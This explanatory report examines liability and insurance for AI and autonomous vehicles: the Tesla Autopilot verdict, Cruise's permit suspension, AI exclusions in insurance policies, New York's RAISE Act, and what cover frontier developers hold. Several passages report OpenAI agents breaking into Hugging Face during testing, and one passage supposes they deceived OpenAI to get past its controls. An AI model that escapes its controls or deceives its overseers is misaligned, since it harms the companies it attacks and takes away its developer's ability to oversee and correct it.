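Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot had a defective design and inadequate warnings. They said Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and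 $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The first two awards are Tesla's 33% share of the victims' losses, which the jury put at about $129 million.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the case was still pending in August. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not bad enough to justify punitive damages, since the jury mainly blamed the driver. Business groups, including a trade association of property and casualty insurers, also filed a brief for Tesla, objecting that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*,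 2026). The court in *The T.J. Hooper* rejected a similar argument about tugboat radios, but that was a negligence case and does not bind a court applying Florida's product liability law.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia sided with Tesla and asked the court to throw out the verdict or reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). That limit would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. If it counted the victims' full losses, the limit would be $387 million and the $200 million punitive award would stand. A bill in the Florida Senate to limit manufacturers' liability for driver-assistance systems stalled in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

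There is no clear public evidence that the verdict has changed Tesla's cars. Tesla had already recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023, after a federal investigation, to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. In early 2026 it stopped using the name Autopilot in its California marketing after the state's DMV threatened to suspend its sales. The lawsuit may have added to the pressure, since the plaintiffs filed it in 2021. But the jury decided the case more than six years after the crash, and Tesla had replaced the software many times by then. Tesla also does not have to pay the damages until the appeal ends.

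### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped on top of her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the legal grounds, including that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. KQED reports that the DMV accused Cruise of failing to disclose full details of the crash, and that Cruise disputed this. Cruise soon stopped its driverless cars nationwide, and General Motors ended the taxi business in December 2024.

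The DMV acted 22 days after the crash and, unlike a jury, did not have to decide how much of the injury was the fault of the human driver who hit the woman first. Cruise settled with her, reportedly for $8 million to $12 million. That was a small sum for a company that General Motors had spent billions on, and losing the permits cost Cruise far more.

Cruise's record was already poor. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco. The rate was 15.5 for human Uber drivers, 14.1 for Waymo's driverless cars, and 58.6 for Cruise's driverless cars in its pilot program and 63.9 in commercial service. Cruise had driven only about 730,000 driverless miles, and companies may have reported minor crashes that Uber drivers did not, but the gap between Cruise and Waymo is large. Cruise must have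 met the $5 million rule throughout to hold its permits, but the rule did not keep its cars off the road or make them as safe as Waymo's.

The permits had not prevented the accident either, and a regulator may hesitate to use a remedy as drastic as a complete suspension. The 2026 rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, speed or operating area instead. No state agency had similar power over OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face, because companies do not need a state permit to train or test a general-purpose model.

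### Payment without proof of fault

Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, argue that ordinary tort law will stop working well once most driving is automated. Without a careless driver, victims would have to prove that software was defective, which requires expensive experts even when the injury is minor. Abraham and Rabin would make manufacturers responsible for all injuries that arise from the operation of highly automated cars. Victims would claim from a fund that manufacturers pay into, and would generally give up the right to sue. The plan resembles workers' compensation, which pays employees for injuries at work regardless of fault. It would take effect only when highly automated cars made up a quarter of registered vehicles.

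Like strict liability, the plan would also give manufacturers a reason to prevent crashes that no court would call their fault, and one software update can fix a whole fleet. But as with the vaccine fund, the charges would have to depend on safety, or a company like Cruise would pay no more than one like Waymo.

*Addressing Manufacturers' Liability in Accidents Caused by Self-Driving Cars*, in the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review, argues that courts should have a chance to apply product liability law before a fund replaces it. The evidence so far partly supports this, since victims do recover money from Waymo, Cruise and Tesla under existing law. But those companies can afford to pay, and a handful of large cases is little evidence of whether people with small injuries can recover too.

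The plan could also discourage automation. In the earlier example, manufacturers pay $20 million when their cars drive and $5 million when people do, although people cause five times as much damage. Making manufacturers pay for every crash would preserve that difference unless human drivers also paid the full cost of their crashes. The fund would also still have to settle disputes about causes, such as whether the Cruise pedestrian's first injuries, which a human driver inflicted, arose from the operation of an automated car.

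### What general-purpose AI lacks

Mileage gives everyone the same measure of how much cars have driven. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that American self-driving cars had 5.4 incidents per million miles in 2025, down from 9.4 in 2024, while the distance they drove grew 3.3 times. The number of incidents therefore nearly doubled even though the cars were getting safer, and a regulator without the mileage would have seen only the increase.

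AI companies can count users, messages and computing power, but these are poor measures of risk. A request for a recipe carries almost no risk, while an agent with access to a bank's servers may carry a great deal. The growing number of suits against OpenAI could mean that ChatGPT is becoming more dangerous, or only that more people are using it and more lawyers know how to sue.

General-purpose AI causes frequent small losses, such as software bugs and false statements in legal documents. Insurers could learn from these losses, at least when a business uses a model for one task. In Waymo's data, minor injury crashes and serious crashes both fell sharply, as expected when the same driving skills prevent both. There is no similar reason to expect a model that makes fewer mistakes in legal documents to be less likely to help someone build a weapon.

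Causation is usually clearer in a self-driving car crash than in harm linked to a chatbot. The damage is visible, and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a recorder that stores sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. AI developers often have detailed logs too, but these do not settle the disputes over causation in the chatbot suicide cases.

Car insurers also had about a century of claims data before driverless taxis arrived. Swiss Re could use it to calculate how many claims human drivers would have produced, and the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studies crashes for the industry. There is no comparable human record for a model that talks to millions of people or escapes from a test. Frontier developers also replace their models every few months, the same problem Jang found with driving software, and they have no equivalent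 of the 116 million miles of driving data.

Some uses of AI are more like driving than others. A company that uses an AI agent to issue refunds can count the transactions, find the errors and compare them with those of its former staff, so its insurer could set a price after a year or two. An insurer covering OpenAI against another breach like the one at Hugging Face would have only a few incidents to study and no reliable count of how many tests had been run safely.

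## What power do state insurance regulators have over AI risk?

An insurer that cannot estimate its losses from AI can stop covering them. To exclude AI losses from its standard policies, it usually has to file the new wording with a state insurance department. Insurers have made thousands of these filings since the summer of 2025, and regulators have rejected very few.

### What an insurance department does

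Every state has a department, usually led by a commissioner, that licenses the insurers operating there. It checks whether they have enough money to pay claims and can ask a court for permission to take over any that don't. It regulates the prices of many kinds of insurance, which must be high enough to cover expected claims but not excessive or unfairly discriminatory. It also reviews policy wording and investigates how insurers treat their customers.

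These powers apply to companies that sell insurance, not those that buy it. A commissioner could fine an insurer for wrongly refusing to pay a claim over a chatbot, but could not order the chatbot's developer to test it. Regulators can influence a developer only by changing what insurers sell, what they charge or what they ask applicants, and only if the developer wants insurance.

State regulators' usual legal tests also have little to do with preventing accidents. A department rejects a price as too low because the insurer might run out of money, not because cheap cover might make customers careless. The two concerns sometimes lead to the same result, since a premium that covers a developer's expected claims also makes the developer pay for its risk. But a regulator worried about insurers' finances has a good reason to let them stop covering AI altogether.

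### From filing to policy

Most American businesses have commercial general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. Insurers usually write these policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. ISO forms underlie about 82% of American property and casualty policies, according to an estimate in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. An insurer can change the coverage by attaching an endorsement, a page that adds or removes terms.

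ISO has an endorsement that excludes generative AI, and it files the wording with the states. An insurer that wants to use the endorsement then files to adopt it or submits its own version. The insurer files through SERFF, an electronic system run by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), and explains the change, lists the policies it affects and proposes a start date.

An analyst at the department compares the form's wording with state law and sends an objection if there is a problem. The insurer can then defend the form, rewrite it or withdraw it. Some objections rest on "desk rules", the department's own interpretations of the law. Milliman, an actuarial firm, notes that regulators usually don't publish these, so insurers learn them from experience.

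How soon an insurer can use the form depends on the state. Under prior approval, it must wait until the department accepts the form or misses a deadline. Under file-and-use, it can start without formal approval, but the department can object later. The insurer then decides which customers' policies will carry the endorsement, usually at renewal.

*Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, which Big "I" wrote for insurance agents, calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer may never use. For example, AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its AI exclusions immediately, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*.

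### Why large buyers escape the review

States review policy wording mainly to protect customers who cannot negotiate it. They assume that a large company has lawyers and a broker to look after its interests, so many states exempt large commercial policies from some or all of the review. New York's Free Trade Zone, created in 1978, lets insurers with a special license sell policies without filing the wording or the price, for instance to a customer that pays at least $100,000 a year for one kind of insurance.

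A company can also buy surplus lines insurance, which comes from an insurer that has no license in the state and does not have to file its policy forms there. A broker normally has to show first that licensed insurers have refused the risk. A 2010 federal law lets large buyers with a qualified risk manager skip that step, and allows only the buyer's home state to regulate the sale. The home state of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta is California, so New York has no authority over the wording of a surplus lines policy sold to any of them.

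A company can set up a captive, an insurer it owns. The captive needs a license from only one state, often Vermont, or from a foreign center such as Bermuda. Regulators there check its finances but have little reason to protect a company from the policy wording of its own subsidiary. The law firm Fenwick, in *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, suggests that companies use captives to pay for AI losses that their other policies exclude. This spreads the cost over time, but the developer still pays it, and nobody outside the company checks the developer's safety unless the captive buys reinsurance.

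Frontier developers are large enough to use all of these routes, so a state's decision about a standard AI exclusion matters mostly to deployers, such as a builder that uses AI to estimate costs or a shop with a chatbot on its website.

### The exclusions

Until recently, most policies did not mention AI, so they covered losses involving it on the same terms as any other loss. Insurers call this "silent AI", and it worries them. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Alan Lyons (2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line that approves a whole batch of faulty goods. The insurer could face thousands of identical claims at once, and it has little past data for pricing that risk.

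ISO published its exclusions in July 2025, and insurers could attach them to policies from January 2026. All are optional. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes the main three:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some copyright claims.
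- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury cover.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy for harm caused by a company's products or finished work.

Each form applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, defined as a machine learning model, trained on data, that can create content such as text, images or code. The definition covers a model that designs a building as well as one that writes advertisements. Under CG 40 47, an insurer could refuse to cover a claim like the Raines' against OpenAI, because it alleges that a chatbot caused a death.

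For most businesses, disputes over AI exclusions will be about small uses of AI. A contractor might use it for one estimate on an otherwise ordinary job, and the insurer might later refuse a claim on the whole project (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). *"A-Eye" on Coverage* (Jones Day, 2026) notes that courts traditionally read exclusions narrowly and expect insurers to write them clearly. No leading case has yet decided how far AI exclusions reach, according to a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026).

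W.R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and lawsuits against company directors. It applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compared exclusions with a catalog of AI threats and matched 39 to Berkley's wording. It matched only three to ISO's CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 because it counted just the threats that their published wording directly covers. However, it predicts that insurers will apply the ISO forms more widely.

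Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that by April 2026, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use ISO's forms or similar ones. Liberty Mutual and AXA accounted for almost 28% of the AI exclusions in a review by Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings. About 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a customer's main policy runs out. This suggests that insurers are protecting themselves first against the largest claims.

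### How often do regulators say yes?

Two widely quoted approval rates seem to conflict. The Information, a technology news site, reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland. Big "I" cites Insuraviews figures that show an approval rate of just over 41% and a rejection rate of less than 1%.

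About 58% of the filings in Insuraviews' review were neither approved nor rejected. The review covered forms submitted between January 1 and April 21, 2026, so regulators had probably not finished with many of them. Others may have come from states where an insurer can use a form without formal approval. Among the filings that were either approved or rejected, the approval rate was more than 97%. The Information also looked at only three insurers. These differences could explain the gap, but neither published summary gives enough detail to prove it.

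Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, later counted 4,078 filing records in 49 states and the District of Columbia by July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 (58%) were already in force. A single form can produce a separate record in each state, so these are not 4,078 different exclusions. All but 123 of the records were for types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy. None of the counts measures how many customers have an exclusion in their policy. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write ISO's forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

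Insuraviews found that regulators rejected exclusions because the wording was too broad, the definition of AI was missing or inadequate, the insurer refused to defend the customer in court, or the form conflicted with a state AI law. Most of these objections protect the policyholder, and none was based on whether removing the cover would make AI more dangerous.

### Does an exclusion make companies more careful?

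The effect of an exclusion depends on what the insurer offered before. A developer with full cover at a price that ignores its safety record has no financial reason to pay for monitoring. An exclusion gives a rich developer that reason, because it would have to pay for all the harm itself.

Silent cover was close to that kind of policy, because insurers had not priced the AI risk and often did not know they were covering it. Trout uses the term "net regulatory effect" for the balance between the safety an insurer induces and the moral hazard its cover creates. Silent AI cover probably induced little safety, so insurers gave up little useful monitoring when they withdrew it.

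The result is different for a company that cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a builder with $300,000 uses AI to design balconies, and there is a 1% chance each year that one will collapse and cause $2 million of harm. An engineer could remove the risk for $5,000 a year. Without insurance, the builder expects to lose only $3,000 a year, so it does not hire the engineer. It would not hire one under a flat-price policy either, but the victims would receive the full $2 million instead of $300,000. An insurer that charged $20,000 less if the builder hired an engineer would persuade it to do so. If the policy excludes harm involving AI, the insurer has no reason to offer that discount.

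Exclusions could still put pressure on developers if deployers responded by avoiding AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) argues that insurers are "regulating by withdrawal", and that for many businesses an uninsurable activity is effectively prohibited. This claim looks too strong so far. In a 2026 survey by the software company ServiceTitan, 38% of contractors reported a measurable business impact from AI, up from 17% the year before, although some may not have known that their insurance had changed.

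Withdrawing cover also does little to reward safety. The standard exclusions apply to every generative model, so a business that switches to a safer one does not get its cover back. Insuraviews' analysts expect some insurers to restore cover for customers who disclose their use of AI and keep records an auditor can check. That would reward careful deployers, and perhaps the developers whose models are easiest to audit.

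*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 paper, raises a longer-term objection. Insurers that stop covering AI also stop collecting the claims data they would need to price it, so they have no clear way back into the market. Lam defends the exclusions, arguing that without them an insurer worried about AI might refuse to insure a business at all, and would then lose data on the business's other risks too. The argument for exclusions is strongest if separate AI policies replace the lost cover, as happened with cyber insurance. Rosanes reports that no licensed insurer yet sells replacement cover for the contractors in the Trades Coverage study, although specialist AI policies exist elsewhere.

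There are too few claims to test these arguments. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that claims had been "very limited" and warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

### The NAIC's AI bulletin

The best-known AI guidance from insurance regulators covers insurers' own use of AI, rather than the safety of AI developers. In December 2023, the NAIC, whose members are the states' chief insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin explaining that insurance law still applies when an insurer uses AI, for example to set prices or decide claims. According to NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (2026), the bulletin sets expectations for how insurers govern, document and test these systems.

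The NAIC cannot make law, so each state decides whether to issue the bulletin. Alaska issued it in February 2024 and Hawaii in December 2025, according to the NAIC's list of adoptions. Twelve states, including California, Florida and Connecticut, are also testing a set of questions that helps examiners decide how closely to inspect an insurer's AI (Fenwick, *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*).

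The bulletin can affect AI developers slightly, because it says insurers should oversee the outside companies that supply their AI. An insurer that uses OpenAI's model to process claims might ask OpenAI for test results, but only as a customer, so OpenAI could refuse and lose the sale. The bulletin does not cover how insurers should assess the AI risks of the businesses they insure.

### New York's two jobs

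New York has given its insurance regulator direct duties over AI developers. The amended RAISE Act will create an office to oversee frontier AI in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and the amended version is due to take effect in January 2027.

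The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Every two years they must file a statement that identifies their main owners, and they must pay a share of the office's running costs.

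A developer has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 might not have qualified, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below the act's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. The incident would count if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but OpenAI could dispute both the deception and the increase in risk. The office might instead learn of the danger from one of the summaries about internal use, if OpenAI had assessed that danger.

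The act does not let the office approve models before release or set safety standards for them. A developer must have a current ownership statement on file to operate in New York, but this is more like registering a business than passing an inspection. Only the attorney general can sue over missing reports, false statements or failing to follow a safety plan, and victims cannot sue under the act. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

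The act also does not connect these duties to the department's work on insurance. Developers do not have to buy insurance, and the office has no explicit power to share incident reports with insurers. The reports are exempt from public records requests, though the office can pass them to other government bodies. Starting in 2028, insurers will be able to read an annual summary that does not name the companies. It could help them estimate how often serious incidents happen, but not which developers are riskier.

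Putting both jobs under one superintendent still has some value. The department's insurance staff know how to examine companies and collect confidential data, and its AI staff may learn which incidents insurers should worry about. The department has also used insurers to improve security. In 2021 it advised cyber insurers to assess how well their customers protected themselves and to remove "silent" cyber cover from other policies. It could give similar advice about AI without a new law, but insurers would not have to follow it.

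### Powers that regulators could use

State insurance departments could start by requiring insurers to give the NAIC separate figures for AI, as they have for cyber insurance since the 2015 reporting year. Insurers would have to mark every claim in which AI played a part, whatever the type of policy. This would be cheap, but the numbers would be small at first and would leave out the losses of developers that insure themselves.

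Regulators could also attach conditions to the exclusions. They already reject vague definitions, and a state could also require insurers to keep covering incidental uses of AI, or deployers that choose independently tested models. The state's insurance department might need a new law to do this, because encouraging safety is not one of its usual grounds for rejecting a policy form. Insurers might respond by raising prices or moving customers to surplus lines, where the condition would not apply.

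A stronger measure would require every general liability insurer to offer AI cover, which customers could decline. California has required home insurers to offer earthquake cover since the 1980s. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake caused far larger losses than insurers had expected, most of them restricted or stopped sales of home insurance in the state, so California created a public earthquake insurer. Insurers required to offer AI cover might similarly restrict or stop sales of general liability insurance if they feared that one failure could hit thousands of customers. A low limit on each policy would reduce that danger but leave large losses uninsured.

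Departments could also ask insurers to estimate their losses if a widely used model failed everywhere on the same day, and publish the combined results. CSIS proposes that licensed organizations assess companies' AI against auditable standards. California does something comparable for wildfires by requiring insurers to give discounts to homeowners who take listed precautions. A list for AI would be harder to write, since nobody has measured how much most precautions reduce claims. But if it rewarded deployers for choosing better-tested models, it could affect even a developer that buys no insurance, because customers using a model with a poor record would pay more for theirs.

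## Who insures AI developers now, and do the terms reward safety?

The largest AI developers carry some insurance, but it covers a small fraction of what they could owe, so they would pay for most harm themselves. Anthropic now has enough cash to pay for almost anything short of a catastrophe. The insurers that test AI systems mostly sell to the companies that deploy them.

### What cover do frontier developers have?

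The most concrete public figure is for OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the company had insurance cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, arranged by the broker Aon. One person told the newspaper that the true amount was much lower. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter article that relays leaked accounts, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, so even $300 million would equal about eight days of revenue.

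Anthropic warns in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (reported in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It adds that a single insurer, or the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (reported in EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Lawyers list risks broadly in these filings so that shareholders cannot later claim they were not warned, but Aon's Kevin Kalinich has also said that the industry lacks enough capacity for frontier developers. By contrast, a single large company can buy billions of dollars of property cover, according to CSIS.

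Anthropic has already faced a claim larger than OpenAI's reported insurance limit. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle authors' accusations that it had downloaded pirated copies of their books. A federal judge approved the deal in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). CSIS says the money comes from Anthropic's balance sheet. Insurance Business' *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) reports only that insurance did not cover the full settlement, so insurers may have paid part of it. A $300 million policy would have covered at most a fifth.

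OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captive insurers, which Microsoft, Meta and Google have used for some cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not have one. CSIS points out that captives do not add to the insurance available on the market.

### Why insurers offer so little

Insurers can survive a large claim from one customer, but Kalinich worries that a single mistake by an AI provider could cause 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Insurance normally works because most customers do not have accidents in the same year, but thousands of businesses now use the same few models.

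The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI in 2025 against nine standard tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk. AI failed three and had significant problems with five. CSIS lists the size of the largest possible loss and insurers' poor knowledge of how customers use AI among the failures. For the third, it names the frequency of losses in one passage and their average size in another. Both are hard to estimate. A false answer from Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, or roughly US$600, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost about US$1.5 billion.

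A survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's insurance market in London found that their views on AI risk mostly rested on opinion rather than data. Insurers that cannot estimate a developer's risk also cannot tell how much a safety measure reduces it, so they have little basis for offering a discount for that measure.

### Are the largest developers judgment-proof?

Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 makes it look much weaker than it is. Most of the loss was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, and that charge grew as the company became more valuable. Its cash flow over the same period was positive $3.9 billion.

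The table compares OpenAI's reported insurance limit and Anthropic's cash with losses of different sizes.

| Loss | Share a $300 million policy could pay | Share $131 billion could pay |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion (Anthropic's copyright settlement) | 20% | All |
| $10 billion (the invented accident used earlier) | 3% | All |
| $1 trillion (a hypothetical catastrophe) | 0.03% | 13% |
| $16 trillion (one estimate of COVID-19's cost to the United States) | 0.002% | 0.8% |

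In the earlier example, monitoring that costs $20 million a year halves a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident. Monitoring would reduce the expected losses of a developer with $131 billion by $50 million, so the developer has reason to monitor even without insurance. An insurer with $300 million at stake would reduce its expected losses by only $1.5 million, which limits the discount it could offer. For ordinary accidents, the developer's own wealth is a much stronger incentive than its insurance. In a trillion-dollar catastrophe, both would fall far short of the full cost.

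Victims of a catastrophe might not get all of the $131 billion in cash, because Anthropic's suppliers would also make claims if the company went bankrupt. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, by Mowshowitz's count. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. If suppliers were owed $400 billion, victims were owed $1 trillion, and everyone ranked equally, the victims would receive about $94 billion, or nine cents on the dollar. However, Anthropic's shareholders could lose the value of the whole business, which is far more than its cash, so they have a stronger reason to avoid a disaster than the table suggests.

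A developer's ability to pay can also change quickly. The maximum award for deliberate copyright infringement is $150,000 per work, so the roughly 480,000 books in Anthropic's settlement could in theory have cost it $72 billion. Anthropic could not have paid that when it agreed to settle in September 2025, shortly after raising $13 billion, but it could today. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so it depends on investors who might stop funding it after a disaster. Google's parent company, Alphabet, makes more than $100 billion in profit a year. Smaller developers, including some that let the public download their models, may be unable to pay damages even for an ordinary accident.

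Some of the claims against OpenAI may not be insurable. Eight states sued it in October 2026 over alleged harm to children (Jones, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Harms Children*). California sued the next month over the attacks on Hugging Face and other companies, accusing OpenAI of developing a dangerous product (Jones, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies*). California law forbids insurers to pay penalties or restitution when the attorney general sues under the state's Unfair Competition Law, and its courts do not let insurers pay punitive damages. OpenAI would have to pay these itself, which preserves the deterrent but gives insurers less reason to check the company's safety.

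### How developers pass the risk to their customers

Developers use contracts to limit what they owe business customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and Anthropic's are similar, according to CSIS. If a clinic paid OpenAI $50,000 a year and a wrong answer led to a $2 million injury claim, the clinic could recover at most $50,000 under the contract. The patient, who never agreed to those terms, could still sue OpenAI directly.

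The main exception is copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect business customers from claims that a model's output infringes someone's rights, and Insurance Business reports that some of Anthropic's promises to cover losses have no cap. The developers are in effect insuring their customers, which gives them a reason to reduce the number of claims, and they can do so by controlling the training data and filtering the output. The contracts offer no similar protection for physical injury, discrimination or cyberattacks.

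Deployers' ordinary insurance leaves large gaps too. The Geneva Association checked 14 AI risks against eight common types of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, cover was available for 13, limited for nine and excluded for 90. These figures overstate the problem, because nobody expects every type of policy to cover every risk. Companies can usually insure against physical injuries caused by a defective AI product, for example. But the gaps have created a market for specialist policies.

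### Cover for underperforming AI

Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI tools since 2018. A software vendor promises its customers that a tool will meet a certain standard, such as catching 95% of fraudulent payments. Munich Re tests the tool, estimates how likely it is to fall short, and pays some of the vendor's losses if it does. According to CSIS, one policy covers a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re evaluated itself. In principle, a more accurate tool should cost less to insure. This kind of insurance works best for narrow tasks where someone can later check whether the answer was right.

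Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a similar policy in 2025 with backing from Chaucer, an insurer in the Lloyd's market. The policy pays legal costs and damages when an AI tool performs worse than expected. For example, it might pay if a chatbot's rate of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. Armilla says it assesses models before insuring them and turns down those that seem too likely to fail.

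Other insurers ask about AI without testing it. Beazley's underwriters require customers to answer structured questions about how they manage AI. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026. Asking questions costs insurers less than running tests, but they rarely check the answers before a customer makes a claim.

### How AIUC-1 works

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up co-founded by former Anthropic employee Rune Kvist, has tried to combine testing and insurance in one product. Its standard, AIUC-1, applies to AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or changing software.

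The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. The requirements on society include preventing people from using an AI agent for cyberattacks or to develop weapons of mass destruction. A company seeking a certificate has to give an accredited auditor, such as the firm Schellman, evidence that it has the required safeguards. At least every three months, outside testers also try to make the agent leak private information, invent facts or use its tools in unauthorized ways.

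The insurance covers losses when an agent fails, for instance by exposing customers' personal data or giving them false information. AIUC advertises limits of up to $50 million, the top of the $25 million to $50 million range that CSIS gives for specialist AI policies. In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced that it had insured its voice agents through AIUC. The companies say this followed more than 5,000 simulated conversations and attacks.

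Kvist told Fortune in 2025 that AI systems that pass the tests can get better insurance terms, much as drivers do for cars with airbags. This is a seller's claim, and outsiders can't easily check it because insurers rarely publish the premiums for negotiated policies. A certificate that shows only that an agent passed also gives the company no reason to do better than the minimum. An insurer could fix this by basing the price on the detailed test results.

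With a $50 million limit, the possible discount is large enough to influence a deployer. If an agent had a 1% chance each year of causing a loss that used up the whole limit, a fair premium would be $500,000. Halving the risk could save the deployer up to $250,000 a year, which would pay for a good deal of testing but would be trivial for OpenAI or Anthropic.

A company can also pass without the underlying model being improved. ElevenLabs lets customers build agents on models from several developers, and a deployer can add its own filters or limit what an agent may do. These changes don't affect how the same model behaves elsewhere. Insurers would need enough claims to tell models apart before they could reward deployers for choosing a safer one.

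AIUC has a conflict of interest because it writes the standard and sells the insurance. A lax test keeps customers who would leave over a strict one, but it also leads to more claims. Those claims discourage laxity less when another company pays them. Armilla and some other specialists design and sell policies that larger insurers back, so the backers bear much of the loss. The specialists still need their backers' trust to stay in business.

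### Has an insurer changed a frontier model?

There is no clear public example of a frontier developer changing a model or delaying a release because an insurer asked it to. Insurance contracts are confidential, so an insurer could have made such a request privately. But an insurer with a few hundred million dollars at risk would have little influence over a company that spends billions on each generation of models. The company could also go without the cover.

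Anthropic said in its filing that it might delay, restrict or cancel a release if its evaluations or monitoring showed that a model needed more testing, according to EconoTimes. It warned investors that this could hurt its competitive position. An insurer could make such a delay easier to justify by charging substantially less for a better-tested model, but it would first have to offer far more cover.

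Insurance for directors and officers may give insurers another way to influence AI developers' safety practices. Once Anthropic sells shares to the public, a serious accident could lower the share price, and shareholders could sue its executives for hiding the danger. Insurance Business reports that Anthropic's costs for this insurance are rising. The insurer would have a reason to ask what executives know about dangerous models, but it could also protect itself by asking them only to disclose the risks more fully.

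### The cost of the retreat

CSIS thinks insurers' retreat from AI will slow its adoption and remove a source of good safety practice. Businesses often refuse to deal with suppliers that cannot show they have insurance. In 2012, for example, the United States and its European allies cut Iran's oil exports sharply by denying insurance to tankers carrying Iranian crude, because most major ports would not admit uninsured ships. CSIS argues that businesses accept insurers' conditions because they cannot operate without insurance, and that these conditions gradually become normal industry practice.

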